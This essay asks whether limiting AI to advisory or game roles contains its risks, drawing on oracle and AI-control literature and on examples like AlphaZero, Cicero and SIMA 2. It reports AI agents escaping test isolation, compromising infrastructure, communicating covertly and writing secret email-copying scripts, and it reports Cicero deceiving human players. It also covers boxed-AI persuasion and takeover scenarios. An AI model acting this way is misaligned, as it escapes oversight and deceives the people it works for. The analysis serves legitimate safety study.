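# Whether restricting AI systems to advisory roles contains their risks

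## What does it mean to restrict an AI to an advisory role?

Restricting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to an advisory role means letting it supply information, analysis or recommendations while people make the decisions and carry them out. Supporters argue that a system that only gives advice, which people may ignore, can do much less damage than one that sends payments, runs software or operates equipment. Writers on the dangers of AI have proposed versions of this restriction since at least 2000, for systems ranging from programs that score loan applications to hypothetical systems far more intelligent than any person.

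An advisory system is an AI whose outputs affect the world only through a person who reads them and decides what to do. An agent is an AI that takes actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, in pursuit of a goal. A loan-scoring program stops being advisory if a bank connects it to its lending software so that a low score automatically rejects the applicant, even though the program produces the same score as before. The AI safety literature has a narrower term, oracle, for a very capable AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

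Many current advisers and agents are built on a language model, a program that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each possible next word or part of a word is. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which the model predicts passages from a large collection of documents and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Further training on examples and ratings of good replies makes the model follow instructions. After that, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the model. The model outputs text, which cannot by itself send an email or move money. To do those things, the model needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and connects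 it to tools. For example, when the model writes a request for a web search in an agreed format, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again.

### Three restrictions

People who want to keep an AI "advisory" may have any of three restrictions in mind. A restriction on subject confines the system to some topic or activity, such as games or entertainment. A restriction on output allows it to produce only advice for a person to read. A restriction on authority and resources limits its permissions, money, computing power and network access. The principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security, is a restriction of this last kind: it gives a system only the access it needs for its task.

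An AI system can be restricted in one way but not in others. A chess program only plays chess, but it makes its moves without anyone's approval. A general chatbot with no tools can discuss almost any subject, but it can only talk. A program that pays invoices up to a fixed limit acts on its own, but its authority is narrow. Restricting a system's output also doesn't limit the resources it uses or the information it sees. A system that only answers questions could still run on an enormous computer and read every file in a ministry.

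### One model in four jobs

Suppose a finance ministry has 100 million to share among departments that have bid for a total of 140 million, and it uses one language model in four ways.

In the first, trainee officials play a budget game. The model plays a rival minister and writes "Fund bid 7", and the game software updates the score. In the second, an official working on the real budget asks the model what bid 7 would cost over five years if wages rose by 4 per cent a year, or which bids pay for the same thing twice. She checks the answers against her own figures and drafts an allocation herself. In the third, the model reads all the bids and produces a ranked list with an amount beside each, adding up to 100 million. The minister reads it and signs. In the fourth, the ministry gives the scaffold a password to the payment system, with a ceiling of 20 million a month. The model writes "Fund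 bid 7", the scaffold turns that line into a payment order, and an official sees the order in a log the next morning.

| Use | Subject | What happens to the output | Authority and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget game | An invented budget | Game software applies it at once | None outside the game |
| Answers | The real budget | An official reads it and does her own drafting | Access to the bids |
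| Recommendations | The real budget | A minister signs or refuses | Access to the bids |
| Payments | The real budget | The scaffold carries it out | Access to the bids and up to 20 million a month |

The model's weights and the sentence it writes can be identical in all four uses, so nobody could tell which job the model was doing by inspecting it. Moving from the game to the answers takes real data and a different reader. Moving from answers to recommendations need not involve any engineering, and a ministry could do it with an office memo. The minister then only has to accept an allocation, while the official who asked questions had to build one herself. Moving from recommendations to payments takes some extra software and a password.

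Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished a "tool" from an agent by its last step in a 2012 passage that Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 16* reproduces. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then displays the result to a user, along with the alternatives and their likely effects, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky offered this as reassurance, because in most software programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, and so can choose to display the answer instead of acting on it. The same separation also makes it easy to change the software later so that it acts on the answer.

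The example also shows that more money can depend on an advisory system than on one that acts directly. The payment system can misdirect 20 million in a month before anyone reacts. The recommendations cover the full 100 million, and only the minister's scrutiny can keep bad ones out of the budget.

### From crime prevention to oracles

*How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* (Whitby and Oliver, 2000) contains an early statement of the proposal. It was a reply to books from the late 1980s and 1990s in which the roboticists Kevin Warwick and Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that machines would overtake humanity. Warwick and de Garis also expected machines to dominate it. Whitby and Oliver argued that a takeover was possible but neither inevitable nor probable, and that society should approach it as crime prevention, by not creating the motive, the means and the opportunity.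 Their safeguards included failsafe mechanisms, "buddy systems", ethical programming and, perhaps most important in their view, humans as the final arbiters of decisions.

Whitby and Oliver's main complaint about Warwick was that he treated intelligence as sufficient for power. They pointed out that the cleverest or best-informed people do not rule human societies, and that power changes hands in far more complicated ways. They also discussed the social scientist Perri 6's argument that machines would need judgement, collective action and vast practical knowledge to take over, and could get these only by becoming full participants in human society. Their takeover would then look like an ordinary rise to power, by means that people usually regard as legitimate. Whitby and Oliver called this a powerful argument but did not think it ruled out a takeover by force. Perri 6's argument poses a problem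 for the advisory proposal, because giving trusted advice is one of the most ordinary and legitimate ways to gain influence.

In terms of the crime-prevention scheme, limits on money, computing power and network access reduce a machine's means, and a human arbiter reduces its opportunity, but none of these restrictions addresses motive. Whitby and Oliver thought motive was the weak point in the predictions they were attacking, because they saw no reason to suppose that designers would program a wish to dominate or that machines would acquire one automatically. Later writers have been less sure. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, summarises an argument by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal. A system pursuing a harmless goal could then have reason to seek both, even if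 nobody had programmed it to want power. The argument applies only to systems that pursue goals, so its relevance to advisory systems depends largely on whether a machine that answers questions has to pursue goals.

Whitby and Oliver did not expect their safeguards to be infallible. The main other factor they considered was ubiquity, the presence of intelligent machines or their effects everywhere. They said it would greatly raise the probability of a takeover, though they did not call it a necessary condition. Machines could become ubiquitous by spreading through existing institutions, so they wanted close scrutiny of any government order requiring every citizen to deal with a particular technology. When they presented the paper, someone objected that electric motors are already everywhere and do no such harm. Whitby and Oliver replied that motors do not run software that can be separated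 from the hardware and do not communicate with one another. Devices with both properties can take on new functions quickly, and "functional creep" could become "a functional gallop". The ministry's model is this kind of device, since it can go from answering questions to paying departments with no change to its weights.

The oracle proposal applied the idea of a human arbiter to a much more powerful machine. Its best-known treatment is in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more intelligent than humans. Bostrom divided such machines into four types, which Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* and its sequel summarise. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-term goals. A tool is a system "not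 designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour".

Bostrom thought oracles, genies and sovereigns could ultimately bring about much the same things, because each could more or less imitate the others. A genie whose owner only commands it to answer questions is in effect an oracle, and an oracle can give step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done. The types differ in the precautions they allow. Operators can isolate an oracle far more thoroughly than a machine that has to act in the world, and Bostrom doubted that a genie in tight physical confinement offered much advantage over an oracle that produced a blueprint for people to inspect. Even so, he did not think it was obvious which type was safest, because an oracle that works perfectly gives great power to whoever controls it, while a sovereign could in principle serve no particular person.

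The types fit everyday systems only roughly. The ministry's model acts as an oracle when it answers questions or makes recommendations, though it is far less capable than the oracles Bostrom had in mind. It resembles a genie when it makes payments. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, restates the genie as a system for tasks achievable with bounded effort and resources, and the model's monthly ceiling matches that condition. Grace suggested instead sorting machines on two scales, how far they pursue goals and how much continuing say people have in what they do. On her reading, even an AI that held an office job and managed its own work would count as a sovereign. The advisory restriction concerns her second scale, oversight, and a system can score high on that scale while still pursuing goals.

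### How a restricted system could still do harm

An advisory AI can cause harm by influencing the person it advises, without anyone intending it. Suppose a ministry's model consistently underestimates the cost of maintaining old buildings, and the minister has two hundred bids to consider in an afternoon. If she signs the model's list of recommended bids unchanged, its error becomes government policy, even though she has followed every formal rule requiring a human decision.

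A person may also want advice for a harmful purpose. For example, an official who intends to send money to a relative's firm could ask which budget lines auditors rarely examine, and a correct answer would do more harm than a wrong one. Grace's summary includes the point that people could misuse an oracle even if it worked as intended. Whitby and Oliver set human malevolence aside as a familiar problem, distinct from a robot takeover, which was reasonable for their question. But anyone asking whether an advisory restriction contains the dangers of AI has to consider it, because the restriction leaves the decision with a person without controlling who that person is.

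Aims hidden in the answers are harder to detect. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reviews ways this could happen with an oracle, which might steer users towards easy and useless questions or favour changes that make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Grace distinguishes two designs that could look alike from outside, using the standard example of a machine that values paperclips. One searches for a plan that would produce many paperclips if people followed it. The other searches for the words that would lead to many paperclips if people heard them. In the ministry, the first design would search for the allocation that best meets the official criteria, and the second for the text most likely to get a signature. Both would print a ranked list, but only the second selects for persuasive wording, which could make a bad plan sound good. A plan from the first may still contain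 a flaw that nobody notices.

Finally, the system or its role may change. The ministry could install a more capable model, connect the existing one to the payment system, or stop checking its lists after a year without trouble. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the same process for a whole society. Artificial general intelligences, systems that match or exceed people across a wide variety of domains, might start as subservient tools. As people came to rely on them, the machines would make a growing share of decisions and become steadily harder to replace.

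These routes can lead to harms of very different sizes. Sotala and Yampolskiy call a risk catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths, and existential if it threatens human extinction. Most harm from AI is far less severe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* covers loss of privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias and effects on employment, among other problems. Even the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, to which rapid automated trading contributed, was neither catastrophic nor existential by these definitions.

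An AI does not have to be an agent to cause ordinary harm. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose algorithm only recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The bank deliberately withholds applicants' race from the algorithm, yet the approval rate for black applicants falls steadily. To correct the fault, the bank would have to examine the recommendations themselves, because a rule that a human must approve each loan is not designed to catch this kind of error.

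A restriction may therefore prevent catastrophe but do little about everyday unfairness, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. The two are still related, because the size of a harm depends partly on how many people take the same advice. If one ministry neglects flood defences on a model's recommendation, the harm is limited to one country, but if ministries in forty countries follow the same model, all forty may neglect their defences in the same year.

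## Why might the restriction be enough?

The case for the restriction starts from the difference between capability and power. A system's capability is what it could do with the right means. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, defines power as "the ability to modify one's environment". A model that could work out how to empty a country's treasury is very capable, but it has little power if it can only show text to one official.

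Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of losing control of AI as a causal chain in which AI systems become more capable, gain power as a result, and escape human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. Researchers worried about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would break the chain earlier, by keeping capable systems from becoming powerful. Whitby and Oliver had also denied that intelligence is enough for power, but Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the engineering in more detail.

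Most of their methods come from existing practice. Least privilege limits what a system can reach. Auditors test it before use and periodically afterwards, and monitoring alerts people when it behaves unexpectedly. Circuit breakers stop it when a measure passes a safe limit, and designers can make its actions reversible. In the finance ministry, the payment system might keep its ceiling of 20 million a month, hold each order for a day so an official could cancel it, and shut down if it paid the same department twice in an hour.

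Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision, however. They argue that review on that scale usually destroys most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving decisions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. Supporters of advisory AI can cite them in favour of restrictions on authority and resources, but Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of the restriction on output, at least as a general rule. Their essay leaves out military AI, which they think needs a separate analysis.

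An adviser's main route to power is through the people it advises, so the risk depends heavily on how persuasive AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own self-interest. They criticise tests in which people only had to say whether they believed a claim, or give up a £20 bonus to charity, since many people donate to charity anyway. Even if the prediction is correct, the advisory proposal needs more, because bad advice can harm people other than the person who accepts it. A minister who signs a poor allocation of building funds isn't acting against her own interests, since she saves an afternoon's work and the leaking roofs affect other people several years later.

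### Limited designs and accountable people

In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Bryson and Theodorou argue that the technical and legal problems of controlling AI are fairly well understood, and that the real difficulty is finding the political will to hold people accountable for it. They advise engineers to build a system from separate modules and let each module learn or plan only within its own task. In a driverless car, one module might hold a map of the roads while another tracks the traffic. Neither can steer, so nothing the traffic module learns will let it move the car. They add that constrained systems learn faster because they have fewer possibilities to search. If so, engineers have a reason to limit a system even if they only want to make a good product.

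They also point out that no chess-learning program has a representation of its power switch or access to a gun, so none will shoot a person who comes to turn it off. A language model's training documents contain many passages about switches, guns and people who turn off machines, so nobody can rely on its ignorance, but engineers can still deny it access to a gun. The safety of a general-purpose adviser therefore has to come from limits on its output and access.

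Bryson and Theodorou's argument about accountability is a separate reason for leaving decisions to people. They say law works mostly by dissuasion. People avoid wrongdoing because they dread prison, isolation and loss, and engineers probably can't build a machine that dreads these things in the same way. If a machine made the decision, the threat of punishment would deter nobody. Restricting AI to advice means a person can answer for the result, but that person must really have made the decision. Bryson and Theodorou complain that a shell company separates the people who decide from the people who would suffer if the company did wrong. A ministry could create the same separation by having a junior official sign hundreds of AI recommendations a day that she has no time to read.

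### Safer, but not safe

Writers on oracles have applied the same reasoning to machines much more intelligent than people. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the 2012 paper on oracles with Sandberg and Bostrom, concluded in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AIs, but not "particularly safe".

An unrestricted AI can talk to people just as an oracle can, so it has all of an oracle's means of doing harm and others besides. Armstrong noted that a machine with access to a factory could find many clever ways to escape, and that physical isolation removes them all. He also thought that a safe oracle would be much easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to share their own values, but they could all agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

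Armstrong's doubts concerned the people outside the box. He cited experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. Yudkowsky succeeded in three of five attempts, although the gatekeepers would have earned $10 by refusing. Five games with so little at stake are weak evidence about a real laboratory, but Armstrong expected a superintelligent oracle to be far more persuasive than any person. It could promise an end to poverty or disease, or supply useful technology with a hidden flaw. It might also become so important to the economy that nobody would dare turn it off, whatever it did.

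This kind of dependence weakens the claim that an oracle is strictly safer. The comparison assumes that people treat both systems alike, but the finance ministry trusted its adviser with the whole budget and trusted its payment system with only 20 million a month.

### The four conditions

Put together, these arguments amount to an inference from four conditions:

- The system acts only through a person.
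- The person can reject bad advice.
- The person's own power is checked.
- The system and its role stay as designed.

If all four hold, an advisory system can cause serious harm only when its bad advice, or a user's bad purpose, gets past both the person who decides and the people who check that person. If any of the four is false, the harm may still never happen, but the argument is no longer a reason to expect that it won't.

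A system that can act without a person can do harm before anyone has made a decision, however good the reviewers are. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when the company was testing several models' skill at cyberattacks. The models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the Hugging Face breach to 11–13 July and says OpenAI discovered suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, too late to prevent the breach. The incident shows that a developer may wrongly believe a system has no network access. But these models were agents working under reduced safeguards, so it does not show that a model with no tools could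 do the same.

In November 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?", the Hindustan Times reports. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that we should keep capable systems from becoming powerful. Russell's example challenges that answer. He said the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, which would mean they used their capability to gain power that nobody had granted them.

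Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded part of this in September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They said they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They still held that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that extra spending on control would probably achieve more than extra spending on alignment. They also noted that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. But they do not consider the problem of controlling more capable agents solved. Their 2025 essay had expected market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control, reasoning that poorly controlled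 AI would make too many errors to be worth using. That pressure is weaker during internal testing, the stage at which the July agents escaped, because errors there don't drive away customers.

A later incident better supports the advisory restriction. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. A system that could not run scripts could have done no more than write them, unless it persuaded a person to run one.

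If the minister can't reject bad advice, the adviser has the same effect as an agent, delayed only by the wait for a signature. To reject it, the minister needs time to read the advice, the ability to recognise that it is bad, another allocation to put in its place, and the freedom to refuse. Armstrong's dependent society would lack that freedom even if everyone knew that the oracle was misbehaving.

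An official whom nobody checks can use correct advice to send money to a relative's firm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email, with no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They would put the main defences where the harm would occur, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training. Their paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) applies the same approach to biological weapons, recommending checks on orders for synthetic DNA and on access to dangerous materials. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations adopt new technology slowly, but they acknowledge that this reassurance doesn't apply to misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

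Finally, if the system or its role changes, evidence about the old arrangement is of little use in judging the new one. Narayanan and Kapoor are reassured that organisations require a system to perform reliably in less critical work before giving it consequential work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would be shut down and redesigned if it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, long before anyone put it in charge of something important. This is a sensible way to catch clumsy systems, but it can also move a system out of its advisory role, because a ministry whose model has given good advice for three years will regard that record as a reason to connect the model to the payment system. A system that behaved well only during testing would pass every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour,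 and they treat it as an important engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of AI.

### What reviewers contribute

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the restriction depends on the reviewers. Suppose a system makes 100,000 recommendations and 100 of them are harmful. An agent would carry out all 100. If people review every recommendation, the number of harmful ones they let through is

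N × h × (1 − c)

where N is the number of recommendations, h is the fraction that are harmful, and c is the fraction of harmful ones that the reviewers catch.

| Arrangement | Share of harmful recommendations caught | Harmful recommendations carried out | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with no review | 0% | 100 | None |
| Adviser with hurried reviewers | 40% | 60 | 1.7 times |
| Adviser with attentive reviewers | 90% | 10 | 10 times |

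The system and its advice are identical in all three rows. Knowing that an arrangement is advisory is therefore not enough to judge how much safer it is. That depends on the reviewers' catch rate, which only observation can establish.

Careful review also takes a lot of time. At five minutes each, 100,000 recommendations take about 8,300 hours to review, or roughly a year's work for five people. At one minute each, one person could review them in a year. Reviewers also refuse some harmless recommendations. If attentive reviewers refuse 2 per cent of these, they block about 2,000 good recommendations while stopping 90 bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect universal review to decay into rubber-stamping because of burdens like these.

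The benefit can shrink even if the reviewers stay equally careful. An organisation that feels safe with its adviser may use it ten times as much. Attentive reviewers would then let through 100 harmful recommendations out of a million, as many as the agent carried out in the original example.

Improving the model can also save reviewers work and lower their catch rate without making anyone safer. Suppose 90 of the 100 harmful recommendations contain obvious mistakes and the other 10 look sound, and attentive reviewers catch only the obvious ones. The developer then improves the model so that it makes 10 obvious mistakes instead of 90. Reviewers who are just as attentive catch those 10 and still approve the 10 that look sound. Their catch rate falls from 90 to 50 per cent, but 10 harmful recommendations get through in both cases.

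Limits on authority reduce the damage that each harmful action can do, rather than the number of harmful actions. Suppose each harmful recommendation that people carry out wastes 20 million. If attentive reviewers let 10 out of 100 through, the loss is 200 million. An agent with no reviewers but a ceiling of 1 million on each payment could lose at most 100 million on 100 harmful actions. With these figures, an agent with narrow authority is safer than a well-supervised adviser on large decisions. Combining attentive review with the ceiling would reduce the maximum loss to 10 million.

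Armstrong suggested an alternative that would take less work than reviewing everything. People would ask an oracle only questions they could answer themselves given enough time, then thoroughly check a random selection of its answers. They would have to choose the selection after the oracle had answered, so that it couldn't behave well only on the questions it expected them to check. Random checks are good at measuring common errors but poor at finding rare ones. A random sample of 1,000 from the 100,000 recommendations would contain one harmful recommendation on average, with a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

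### One model advising many bodies

The calculation so far does not account for whether harmful recommendations happen together. Suppose the 100,000 recommendations go to 100 national grain agencies, 1,000 to each, and every agency has attentive reviewers. If the 100 harmful recommendations are unrelated mistakes, about 10 will get past the reviewers, scattered across different agencies and subjects. The chance that more than 20 get through is less than one in a thousand.

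Now suppose that all 100 harmful recommendations come from the same model, which underestimates the risk of drought and advises every agency to sell its emergency stocks. The reviewers have similar training and rely on similar figures, so an argument that convinces one of them is likely to convince the others. In the extreme case, there is a 90 per cent chance that every agency rejects the advice and a 10 per cent chance that every agency follows it. The average number of harmful sales is still 10, but the actual number is now either 0 or 100. If 10 agencies sell their stocks and a drought comes, they can buy grain from the other 90, but if all 100 sell, no agency has grain to spare.

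A shared model can also weaken the checks on the person who decides. A legislator or auditor who asks the same model whether the sale was wise may get the same mistaken reassurance, so two conditions that look independent can fail together.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a similar danger when they imagine one agent controlling almost every consumer device and causing catastrophic data loss. They regard such concentration of power as a bigger problem than AI accidents, and they favour decentralisation and resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Armstrong proposed putting the same question to several different oracles and comparing their answers. To escape detection, a lying oracle would have to tell the same lie as the others, which is unlikely if they differ enough and cannot communicate. It may be hard to keep them from communicating, since OpenAI says that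 its models used unauthorised channels to do so during the July tests. The comparison is also better at exposing lies than mistakes. If a hundred grain agencies bought advice from five companies whose models had all learned from the same outdated rainfall records, the five models could agree and still be wrong about the drought.

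## Does confining AI to games and entertainment contain it?

Confining an AI to a game contains it very well if the AI can only make legal moves. The AI company DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level, but it is hard to see how it could hurt anyone.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero picks a chess move. A neural network, which has adjustable weights like those of a language model, takes the position as input and assigns a probability to each of 4,672 possible moves. That number is the 64 squares a piece could leave multiplied by 73 ways of leaving each one: 56 moves along a line or diagonal, 8 knight's moves, and 9 ways to promote a pawn to something other than a queen. The software sets the probability of every illegal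 move to zero. AlphaZero then simulates how the game might continue, concentrating on promising moves, and in a match it plays the move it has simulated most often.

The program learned by playing against itself. It started with the rules and random moves, and played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. An automatic procedure adjusted the weights to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

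Here z is the result of a game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's forecast of it, so the first term penalises bad forecasts. The middle term pushes the network's move probabilities, p, towards the moves that the simulations favoured, π. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. The formula refers to nothing outside the game. After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

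A stronger AlphaZero would win more games, but it would still only output legal moves. Nobody has to trust its aims or review its choices. It isn't an advisory system, so its safety doesn't come from the four conditions. It comes from three other features:

- The program's outputs form a closed set, and none of them does anything outside the game.
- The program has no person to persuade.
- Nobody reuses the program for other work.

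Limiting a program to a few outputs doesn't by itself make it safe. A program that could output only "wait" or "launch" would have fewer options than AlphaZero, which has 4,672, but it would be far more dangerous if someone connected it to a missile.

Reuse is hard to rule out because people can reuse a program's method as well as the program itself. Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of chess, shogi and Go, so the weights that play chess can't play Go. But the same algorithm learned all three games with almost the same settings. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, a Google DeepMind article, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) say the company applied the foundations of its game research to AlphaFold, which helped solve protein structure prediction.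 AlphaFold has been good for science, but it shows that limiting AlphaZero to board games did not stop its methods from being used elsewhere.

### A game with conversation

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game about rival European powers. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. Like AlphaZero's moves, Cicero's orders came from a closed set, but it negotiated with human players in ordinary language.

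Cicero played very well. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, reports that it beat human experts and describes a game in which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, over 200 player-hours in total, and found that Cicero consistently outplayed them.

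Researchers disagree about how much deception contributed to Cicero's wins. *AI Deception* describes several incidents that Meta's paper did not report. In one, Cicero made a commitment that, according to the survey, it never intended to keep. In another, it agreed not to attack Russia and then attacked. In a third, after its computers went down for ten minutes, it explained its absence to another player as if it were a person with a girlfriend. Wongkamjan and colleagues converted the messages in their games into a formal representation of their meaning to separate tactics from general conversation. They concluded that Cicero won through strategy and struggled with both deception and persuasion.

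These findings are compatible. A few striking messages show that Cicero could mislead people, but not how often it did so or whether it won games that way. Premeditation is also harder to prove than a broken promise. A program that recalculates its plan each turn could promise peace while its plan was peaceful, then attack because a new plan scored better. To prove premeditation, a critic would have to show that the plan already included the attack when Cicero made the promise.

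The invented girlfriend matters more for containment than the attack on Russia. Diplomacy players expect broken treaties, and a betrayed player loses only pieces. The girlfriend message gave someone a false belief about the real world, that a human was writing to them. The game's rules limited which armies Cicero could move, but not what a player might believe after reading its messages. Cicero made little use of this freedom, and its weakness at persuasion is reassuring about Cicero, but newer chatbots may be much more persuasive.

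### Games as training grounds

Researchers also use game worlds to train agents for other work. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that plays many 3D video games. It contains a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, so it can hold a conversation, reason about an instruction and act on it. For example, when a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red one and went there.

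SIMA 2 receives only what a player would see on screen. It writes text in a fixed format, which software converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of 96 standard keys. This is a closed set of outputs, like AlphaZero's, but people use the same keys and mouse to send emails, write programs and transfer money. SIMA 2 is therefore confined only by the software, which passes its key presses to a game and to nothing else.

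The team first trained the agent on recordings of people playing. In some sessions one person gave instructions while another carried them out, so the recordings linked words to actions. The agent then practised tasks that software could check. In the games it had trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players, although it could still improve at combat and gathering resources. The team also tested it in games it had never seen, and let it improve in new worlds, where Gemini set the tasks and scored the attempts.

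SIMA 2's makers intend these skills to be used beyond games. The SIMA Team call the work a path towards agents for virtual and "eventually, physical worlds", and mention robotics. Moufarek and Bolton list uses within the games industry, such as companions for players and automatic testing of unfinished games, but they also hope the skills will one day help with real-world problems. It is unclear how much will carry over. Julian Togelius, a researcher at New York University who did not work on SIMA 2, said in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games", and was open-minded about the system's potential for robots.

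The company is taking precautions while it trains its agents. Its next project uses EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share one universe with its own economy and wars. Moufarek and Bolton say the research will begin in an offline copy with no live players, then move to a related game where people and agents can mix. They would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself only once the agents' capabilities are mature. This order is sensible, because an agent's early mistakes do less damage in a copy of a game than in a warehouse. But it protects people only during training. The fourth condition was that the system and its role stay as designed, and the designers plan to change the agents' role.

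### Ranking what people see

An AI can affect people through entertainment even when it writes nothing. A social media feed often uses a ranking program to order the posts a user sees. The program can only arrange what people have already written, but it may do this for millions of people, and nobody approves each arrangement before a user sees it.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, measured how the order of posts in a feed affects affective polarization. They note that normally only platforms can study their own ranking programs, so they built a method that reorders a person's feed in real time without the platform's help. They ran a preregistered ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 participants during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed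 antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. Some participants saw more of these posts near the top of their feeds, and others saw fewer.

The participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw more hostile posts became about 2 points cooler on average, and those who saw fewer became about 2 points warmer. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users could not notice the reranking and that the team had removed no posts. This makes the second condition, that a person can reject bad advice, hard to apply, because participants could scroll past a post but could not object to a reranking they didn't know about.

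Two points out of 100 is a small change for one person. It can matter across a large audience because everyone moves in the same direction. Imagine that ordinary events push each person's feelings up or down at random, typically by 20 points. If these pushes are independent, they largely cancel out. The typical change in the average of n people is

20 / √n

which is only 0.02 points for a million people. A ranking program that cools everyone by 2 points cools the average by the full 2 points, a hundred times as much. For any one person the random events matter ten times more than the program, but for the average of the whole population the program matters far more.

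Small changes can also matter when a decision is close. Suppose a candidate is about to lose an election with 10 million voters by 40,000 votes. If a change to people's feeds makes one voter in 400 switch to her, she gains 25,000 votes and her opponent loses as many, so she wins by 10,000.

However, the experiment is weak evidence for an effect on the election. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings, and people can feel warmer towards a party without voting for it. If supporters of both parties warm to the other party equally, the votes that change may cancel out. Ten days is also too short to show whether the effect would fade as people got used to the new feed or accumulate over years. And the experiment changed only a few people's feeds. If a platform changed every feed, politicians and publishers would adapt their posts to the new ranking, which could make the effect larger or smaller.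 A small effect on a large audience is important only if the effect is real and lasts, because multiplying an estimate by a hundred million also multiplies its errors.

### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a character and keeps up a personal conversation, sometimes for months. It can say almost anything, and its purpose is to form a relationship with its user. Families have blamed chatbots for several deaths, even though companion chatbots only talk and so should be among the safer uses of AI by the standards of the advisory proposal.

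The best-known case concerns Character.AI, a company whose users chat with characters created mostly by other users. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She claimed that the company failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, which caused him to withdraw from his family, and that it did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google settled her case and four others on terms that were not immediately available. A few months earlier, the company had said it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots.

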